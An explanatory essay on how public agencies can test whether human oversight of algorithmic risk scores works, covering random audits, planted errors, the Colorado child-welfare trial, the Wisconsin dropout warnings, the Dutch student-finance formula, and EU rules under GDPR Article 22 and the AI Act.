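The simplest way to estimate how many cases a score wrongly clears is to investigate a random sample of the cases it cleared. Suppose a tax office's score clears 50,000 returns a year. Staff fully examine 500 of them, chosen at random, and find 10 that the office should have stopped. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 4%, or 500 to 2,000 returns a year. With the same error rate, a sample of 2,000 would narrow the range to 1.4% to 2.7%. If staff found no errors in 500 returns, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

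The width of the range depends on how many returns staff examine and hardly at all on how many the office handles, so the check takes a smaller share of staff time at a large agency. At three hours each, 500 examinations would take 1,500 hours, almost a year's work for one person. The check would also mean examining 490 people whose returns gave no reason for it.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. If they wrongly object to 1% of the 490 correct returns, they will report about 15 errors instead of 10, making the score look 50% worse than it is. A second reviewer could check those 15 files in a few days.

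An agency can reduce the cost by sampling risky cases more heavily, as long as it records each case's chance of being picked. If the benefit office opens one in 20 of the claims scored at 10% and one in 100 of those scored at 4%, it can count each fraud it finds in the first group as 20 frauds and each in the second as 100. It also has to repeat the sampling, because a score can fail the day after a review. Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap the organisation can tolerate.

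A sample of cleared cases reveals only lenient errors, so to find people it wrongly accused or refused, the agency has to sample decisions that went against them. The two offices with clear and unclear letters each lost eight appeals per 1,000 decisions, although one had made 10 mistakes and the other 100. If each office sent 200 randomly chosen decisions to the tribunal, whether or not anyone had appealed, and the tribunal caught every mistake, it would reverse about two from the office with 10 mistakes and 20 from the office with 100. That gap is too large to be chance. The people whose decisions the tribunal reversed would also get what the office owed them.

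The tribunal has to hear the claimants, because if it reviewed only the file, it would uphold mistakes like the fraud finding against the cleaner. Hearings take time, and some claimants will have moved or will not reply. If the office replaces these claimants with people who are easier to reach, it will miss many of those who never received the original letter. It should instead report how many people it could not find.

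### Testing the people who check the score

An agency can plant errors to measure how many wrong recommendations its officials catch, which an override rate can't show. Suppose the benefit office takes 40 claims that a tribunal has already decided, changes the names, attaches the wrong recommendation to each and slips them into the normal queue. If officials reject 12 of the 40, they catch about 30% of such errors, with a range of roughly 17% to 47%. If a random review has also shown that 10% of real recommendations are wrong, about 7% of all claims are probably getting a wrong recommendation that nobody corrects.

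The office needs to plant some correct recommendations as well, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error. The test takes officials' time and may reduce their trust in the office. It also needs a safeguard so that no invented claim leads to a real payment or investigation.

The main weakness of planting errors is that testers can only plant the ones they think of, which may be easier to spot than real ones. The accidental fault in Allegheny County avoided this problem, but planted files can also test whether officials notice when the software works as designed and is still wrong about the person.

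In a blind second decision, two officials decide the same claim without seeing each other's answer. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 18% of claims, they are wrong at least 9% of the time on average. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on errors, because two officials who rely on the same misleading record can make all the same mistakes.

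If chance decides which of the two officials sees the score, the comparison also measures how the score influences their decisions. Suppose the officials who see it stop payments on 90 of 300 claims, while those who don't see it stop payments on 60 of the same claims. The score has raised the share of stopped claims by about ten percentage points, although some of the difference may be due to chance. To learn whether the 30 extra stops were right, the office would have to investigate those claims. Because two officials review each claim in the sample, it takes twice as much staff time.

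All these checks can miss correct decisions with bad explanations. To find them, a reviewer has to read each decision letter next to the file and check whether the stated facts are true and whether they affected the decision. Suppose a claimant's score is 52%, the threshold is 40%, and the letter gives two changes of address as the reason. The reviewer removes both changes from the file and recalculates the score. If it only drops to 50%, they were not the reason. Reviewing 200 letters at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours.

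An official can still write a reason that fits the file but played no part in the decision, and a letter can be accurate but unclear. The office could ask a few outsiders to read each letter and explain what they would have to prove in an appeal. If they can't, the letter probably doesn't make this clear to the claimant.

### A randomised trial in child protection

The most direct way to test whether an agency's use of a score makes people better off is to randomly choose which cases get the score, then compare what happens to people using records the score was not built to predict. Checking a sample of decisions can show whether each one was right, but not whether using the score helped people. Accuracy doesn't measure this either, because it can rise while the score does harm.

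Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a child-welfare scoring tool in a large Colorado county. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report on the next weekday and decides whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of placement in foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20, and the AUC was 0.76. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

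Between November 2020 and March 2022, a trial covering 4,681 children randomly determined whether the team could see each household's score. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The investigators who visited families did not receive the score.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to test whether children were safer. Foster care placements would have been a poor test because the agency itself decides on them. Their index of harm combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect, including visits for injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented.

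Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who went into foster care than for the others. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The share of children whose index values were in the top 1% of the whole sample fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

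The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit beforehand, but not the method of combining them, so the main result is somewhat less secure than its p-value suggests. Other methods of combining them also pointed to less harm, though the weakest of those results had a p-value of 0.10.

Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen different children to investigate, although they did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores. A manager who checked only whether staff followed the score would have concluded that it changed nothing. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also seemed to come to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. According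 to the meeting notes, teams with the score talked more about custody and recent changes in the family. The score may have saved them from having to piece together a family's history and left more time for the new allegation.

Following the score automatically would probably not have worked better. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the software, the result was not clearly better than what the teams achieved when they could see the score.

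Access made no significant difference to further reports or to foster care placements, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in placements. Gaps in harm between groups of children seemed to narrow, but not significantly. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for these gaps because of a statistical software error, which the researchers have since corrected.

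The trial took place in one fairly wealthy, mostly white county where staff decide in teams, and it is part of a research programme co-led by one of the tool's developers. Hospital records also don't show how the agency treated parents. Families the teams decide not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so they cannot correct their file before the next report.

A trial like this takes a long time, needs outside data, and denies some people a tool that may help them, though nobody knew whether this one would help until the trial was over. An agency that can't introduce a score everywhere at once could randomly choose which offices get it first. The offices still waiting would serve as a comparison group, without the score being delayed longer than necessary.

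### Accurate dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department had an accurate risk score but much weaker evidence that it helped anyone. Starting in the fifth grade, the department estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later outcomes and found an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of the high-risk pupils.

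If the warnings worked, labelling a pupil as high risk should have made that pupil more likely to graduate. There was no randomised trial, but the software assigned the labels by a fixed cut-off, so pupils just above and just below it were nearly alike except for the label. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, Perdomo and colleagues estimate that the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6.

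That range is too wide to show whether the warnings worked. If the estimate stayed the same, the researchers would need about twice as many pupils near the cut-off to distinguish it from zero. To detect a gain of two points, they would need almost 12 times as many. The method is cheap because it uses existing records, but it measures only the effect of the label at the cut-off, so it would miss any benefit to pupils in much greater danger of dropping out.

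In the same records, the scores generally underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, and the error was larger for White pupils. Among pupils with an 80% graduation rate, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils at equal risk.

Liu and colleagues add that the state gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on a score and did not systematically record how schools responded. If a pupil with a high-risk label dropped out, nobody could tell from the state's data whether the school had offered help that failed or no help at all. A record of the help each pupil received would have cost far less than a trial and might have explained the uncertain result.

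Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. They estimate that choosing whom to help from school and district data alone would have raised graduation at least as much, because pupils' chances depended so strongly on their school and district. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Their argument depends on help working equally well for everyone who is not already very likely to graduate. If that assumption is right, an agency could keep improving its AUC with more personal data without helping any more pupils.

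Randomised evidence on similar systems is also modest. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools, about half of which introduced an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the system had no effect on the other outcomes, including suspensions and low grades.

Wisconsin's AUC was higher than Colorado's, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the two scores predicted different things. In Colorado, the score reached a team while it was making a specific decision, whereas a Wisconsin school counsellor had to log on to a website and then work out what to offer. That may be why only one of the two studies found a clear benefit, but schools and child protection differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this.

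### Whom a Dutch formula sent to investigators

An agency without outcome data or a trial can still learn something by counting whom its score flags for investigation. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a points formula to help decide which students to check for falsely claiming a grant for living away from their parents. The formula relied mainly on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and a total of 60 or more counted as high risk. A 21-year-old living three kilometres away got 65 points for age and distance. The formula multiplied this by 1.2 for students at the lowest levels of vocational education, giving 78 points, and by 0.8 for university students, giving 52.

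The formula did not include origin, and DUO had no data on individual students' backgrounds. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) therefore used software to divide 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups that the formula treated differently. The formula marked 50% of students in one group as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. From national statistics, the researchers estimated that 41% of the first group had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% of the others.

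The pattern went unnoticed for more than ten years, while the formula scored over 350,000 students. Monitoring for changes would not have revealed it, because the formula treated these groups unequally from the start. In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

This kind of audit is inexpensive because it mostly uses data the agency already has. But it measures who gets checked, not whether the checks were justified. The software formed the groups from the same three facts that the formula used, so it is unsurprising that their risk scores differed. The informative finding is how closely the groups matched migration background.

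DUO knew whether the grant was justified for only 3,179 students, whom its staff had reviewed by hand, and the formula had influenced which students they reviewed. If DUO had also checked a random sample from each group, it could have learned whether students in the first group broke the rules more often. Under European law, a neutral rule that weighs more heavily on one group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. DUO would have needed figures like those from a random sample to show that its formula met this test.

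## Legal and organisational remedies, and how they can fail in the same way

European law also regulates how an organisation reaches a decision, whichever group the decision affects. It aims to have a person scrutinise the case. Inspectors can rarely observe scrutiny, so they usually judge compliance from records such as a signature, a log entry or a training certificate, which are also proxies. A useful test of each duty is whether an agency could meet it on paper while its officials approve 80 files a day without reading the claimants' letters.

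### The ban on decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A benefit office would normally need such a law, and the regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose. The court added that the law must at least let people ask for a human to step in, give their side and challenge the decision.

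Agencies can avoid the ban more easily because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official takes part in the decision, the ban no longer applies, and neither does the guaranteed right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. An agency therefore gains by adding a person to the process, even if that person doesn't review the case. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this and wrote in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), quotes these guidelines.

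That rules out a clerk who has no power to refuse. It is harder to apply to an official who has that power but only six minutes per file, because the record shows a name and a decision either way. An inspector would need to see how long each file was open and whether the official looked at anything besides the score.

The ban itself may change. According to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, the European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026) objects to this as one of several weakened protections. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations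 over the final text were still ahead when White reported the agreement a day later in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### When the score is the decision

The CJEU's 2023 case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about the data behind it, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But lenders generally don't have the details of how SCHUFA calculates a score, so the lender that refused OQ could not explain hers.

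The court closed this gap by ruling that the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, that SCHUFA calculated it automatically, and that the result affected people significantly because banks refused almost everyone whose score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took its account of the banks' refusals from the German court's description of the case.

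The judgment concerns private credit and does not decide how the rule applies to public bodies. Its reasoning would fit best where one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, as when a ministry's software profiles people for a local job centre. On that reasoning, the job centre's formal power to choose another profile would not by itself exempt the profiling from the rule if staff hardly ever used that power. A separate directive applies a similar rule to police work.

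The test depends on what officials do, so an agency can't meet it with a signature alone. But the court set no figure for "strongly". Polish caseworkers corrected fewer than 4% of profiles, which a claimant's lawyer could cite as proof that the decisions were automated. An agency worried about such a claim could tell its staff to disagree with the software more often, then cite the override rate in its defence.

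### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Dutch authority acknowledges that nobody has fully defined "meaningful". Its draft lists questions for the people who design or carry out human review, such as whether reviewers have information that the software lacks, and whether they can correct or disregard the software's data. For example, software might draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field, whereas a reviewer could find out that the person has a protected address. The authority warns that if reviewers have no room to consider such information, the decision may still count as solely automated.

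In another of its examples, an insurance intermediary tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. Those reviewers might have enough time, information and authority and still not protect any policyholders.

The draft states that it is not a checklist and warns that its many questions can distract from a larger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully someone reviews it. Agencies may use it as one anyway. The benefit office could truthfully answer that its officials have more information than the software, because the cleaner's letter is in the file. It would be more revealing to ask how many such letters officials opened last month and how often they then changed the decision.

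In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper examines why oversight becomes symbolic and gives no legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the reviewer must have a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role.

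Its examples show how an agency can meet one condition without the others. Polish caseworkers could overrule a profile, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. England's exam regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the grading algorithm was applied. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that decisions are fully automated and organise its oversight to match. An agency that did this would no longer benefit from pretending that its officials make the decisions.

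### Article 14 and its new dates

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

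A developer could arguably meet this last requirement with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. Awareness would also do little for an official who doubts the score but follows it to avoid blame. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. Its strictest procedure covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This procedure does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if a law treats it as disproportionate.

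Most public scores don't yet have to meet Article 14. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include decisions about public benefits. The regulation gives late technical standards and unfinished national supervision as reasons. Systems already in use on the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefit office that installed a score in mid-2027 and didn't change its design would have about three years before Article 14 applied.

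The same regulation no longer requires organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, and offering a course could meet this requirement even if nobody learned much from it.

Another of its changes makes real scrutiny easier by allowing organisations that use AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency in the Dutch student finance agency's position might now be able to test for discrimination directly, if its formula counts as an AI system and it can get the data.

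### Proof before adoption

In his 2022 article on human-oversight policies, Ben Green argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, requiring human oversight can therefore make things worse. It legitimises flawed tools and creates a false sense of security, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to repair or reject.

Suppose a ministry will accept a benefit score only if no more than 5% of final decisions are wrong. The score is wrong in 10% of cases, so the ministry would normally reject it, but the supplier promises that officials will catch 70% of the errors, which would leave 3% of decisions wrong. The ministry approves the score on that basis. In practice, officials catch 30% of the errors, so 7% of decisions are wrong.

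The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in some cases. The supplier relied on doctors to notice, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't know it well enough. The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, yet ask the operator to check the machine.

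Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process.

Staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong, which suggests that people can sometimes oversee a score. The case for Green's remedy requires only that oversight works in some offices and fails in others, and that an agency can't tell without testing whether its own oversight works.

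A strict demand for proof could also keep out useful tools. A county that had to prove the benefit first could not have run the Colorado trial of the child-welfare score. An exception for limited trials would solve this. A fair rule would also compare the tool with the officials it assists or replaces, since their error rate may be high and they never had to meet the same demand for proof.

Proof can also become a formality. An agency could submit a good AUC on old records and a pilot in which officials knew researchers were watching. A public hearing would reveal the weakness of this evidence only if someone asked what the AUC had measured or repeated the pilot under an ordinary workload.

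### Using AI to check the agency

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a proposal from American administrative law, starts from the opposite complaint, that government already has too much procedure. It describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which agencies need expertise to handle complex problems but become harder for courts, legislators and the public to check as they gain it. Courts responded by requiring records and reasons, and increasingly reviewed agencies' procedure because they could not judge the substance of their decisions.

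Each requirement made single decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to understand. Revising one limit on fine-particle air pollution took the United States three years and drew 700,000 public comments. The law required a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis, but the agency produced a 200-page preamble.

Caputo argues that AI could change this by making complicated records much easier to examine. Courts and legislators could use it to find the assumptions a decision depends on, and to test the reasoning instead of confirming that the paperwork exists. He proposes three legal rules for agencies that use AI themselves. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A large enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new public procedure. Courts would defer to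 agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

In public scoring, software could review decisions that nobody now examines. Australia's appeals branch could not read the tribunal's 13,000 rulings a year, but software could have read them all and grouped those that rejected income averaging. Software could also check decision letters. Suppose an agency sends 50,000 a year, and 2,000 of them give a reason that the file doesn't support. Staff who read a random 200 will find about eight of the faulty letters. If software instead reads every letter, catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag 1,600 faulty letters and 2,400 sound ones. Staff then have 4,000 letters to check instead of 50,000, and can correct 1,600.

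But the software's flags are themselves a score, and it misses 400 faulty letters. The agency would still have to read a random sample of the letters the software passed. Officials might also start using a writing assistant that produces whatever the checking software accepts. If a court sees only the passages the software selected, whoever configures the selection gains some of the influence that Niu attributes to imperial chancellors.

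Caputo's audits could fail in a similar way. The American hospital score would have passed an audit against spending records. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, which keeps the cost down, but the cleaner wouldn't learn from it why the office stopped her payments. Caputo considers his three rules feasible with current technology, after testing in each field, but calls full review of whether decisions are substantively right more speculative. His legal design is not supported by results from any agency.

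### How a safeguard becomes a target

Organisations can adopt safeguards without waiting for a law, but staff will adapt to these as they do to any metric. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could satisfy a metric without serving its purpose. He also stresses that every improvement sacrifices some speed, simplicity, fairness or trust. Pre-gaming changes the assessment of each safeguard below.

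An override quota, which requires officials to reject a minimum share of recommendations, is meant to counter automatic agreement. If the score is wrong less often than that, officials have to reject correct recommendations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the quota is 5%, so officials must reject 50. Even if they find all 20 errors, they must also overturn 30 correct recommendations. That leaves 30 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed anything. A maximum can also turn into a target. Manheim cites limits on the hours that airline crews may work, which airlines began to treat as the number of hours to schedule.

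The effect of requiring written reasons depends on who has to give them. In Poland, only caseworkers who rejected a profile had to write a justification. If agreeing required an equally long one, overriding would take no extra work, and the official in the earlier blame calculation would override when more than 80% sure of an error, instead of 90%. The threshold would still be high because the blame would remain unequal. The agency could then report that 100% of decisions have written reasons, even if officials paste in the same paragraph each time.

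Using several metrics at once helps when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five metrics has a one-in-five chance of missing a loss of scrutiny. If these chances are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 times. If the metrics always fail together, all five will miss it one time in five. The benefit office's AUC, hit rate, speed and share of decisions with reasons all come from one database, which does not record how carefully officials read. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat on every test. He still favours adding even a rough measure of a neglected goal. Judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic implicitly gives art and science a weight of zero.

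A metric is harder to manipulate if staff don't know about it, or if the agency chooses its weights at random or sets them after the work is done. But Manheim notes that secrets leak as people see what earns rewards, and that weights chosen afterwards can look arbitrary or invite favouritism. He adds that public authorities have a greater duty to be fair than private firms. Whether secrecy is fair depends largely on who it is kept from. The Polish ministry hid the scoring rules from the unemployed people whose help depended on them. But an agency can conceal from its officials which files it will re-examine next month without taking away any claimant's ability to contest a decision.

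Even then, if managers use the results from planted errors to rank officials, staff will have a reason to warn each other about suspicious files. A similar change of use happened in English schools, where a short phonics test introduced to identify children who needed help with reading soon became a way to grade schools and teachers.

Before a recommendation is approved, an agency can require a second signature, or require officials to record their own view before they see the score. The EDPS recommends both where time allows. Suppose two officials each independently catch 30% of wrong recommendations. Together they catch 51%. But each may check less carefully because the other is there. If both drop to 15%, together they catch only 28%, fewer than one careful official alone. The second official is more likely to think independently if they don't know what the first decided. The recorded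 view can also become a formality if officials type in a placeholder and replace it once the score appears.

Requiring a supervisor's approval before the office stops someone's payments, whatever the software recommended, protects the claimant, whereas requiring approval to reject a score makes the score harder to override.

### Which remedies someone has tested

The remedies with the best evidence are changing the American hospital tool's target variable and giving the Colorado teams access to a score. Random review is a sound way to measure errors, but it improves decisions only if someone acts on the findings.

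The evidence for training and explanations is thinner. According to the EDPS, research has found that people rely less blindly on software if their training exposes them to its failures. One study that the paper cites found that explanations can reduce excessive reliance when a task is hard and the explanation simple, but others found the reverse. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. A duty to explain the score to officials could therefore produce more confident mistakes.

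Airport security already uses a form of planted error. Software inserts images of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they found them. The EDPS recommends this for other kinds of oversight but gives no figures on how much it improves detection. A benefit official would also have to spot something less distinct than a weapon, such as a plausible explanation for irregular hours.

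Override quotas, secret metrics, Caputo's deference to audits and Green's public approval are so far supported mainly by argument. Manheim's advice rests on reasoning and examples. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, who include computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

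An agency could apply Green's demand for evidence to the safeguards themselves. Before requiring a second signature everywhere, the benefit office could introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its officials and plant the same wrong recommendations in both groups' files. If the second signature raised the share of errors caught from 30% to 51%, about 85 planted files in each group, spread over many officials, would give the office an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.
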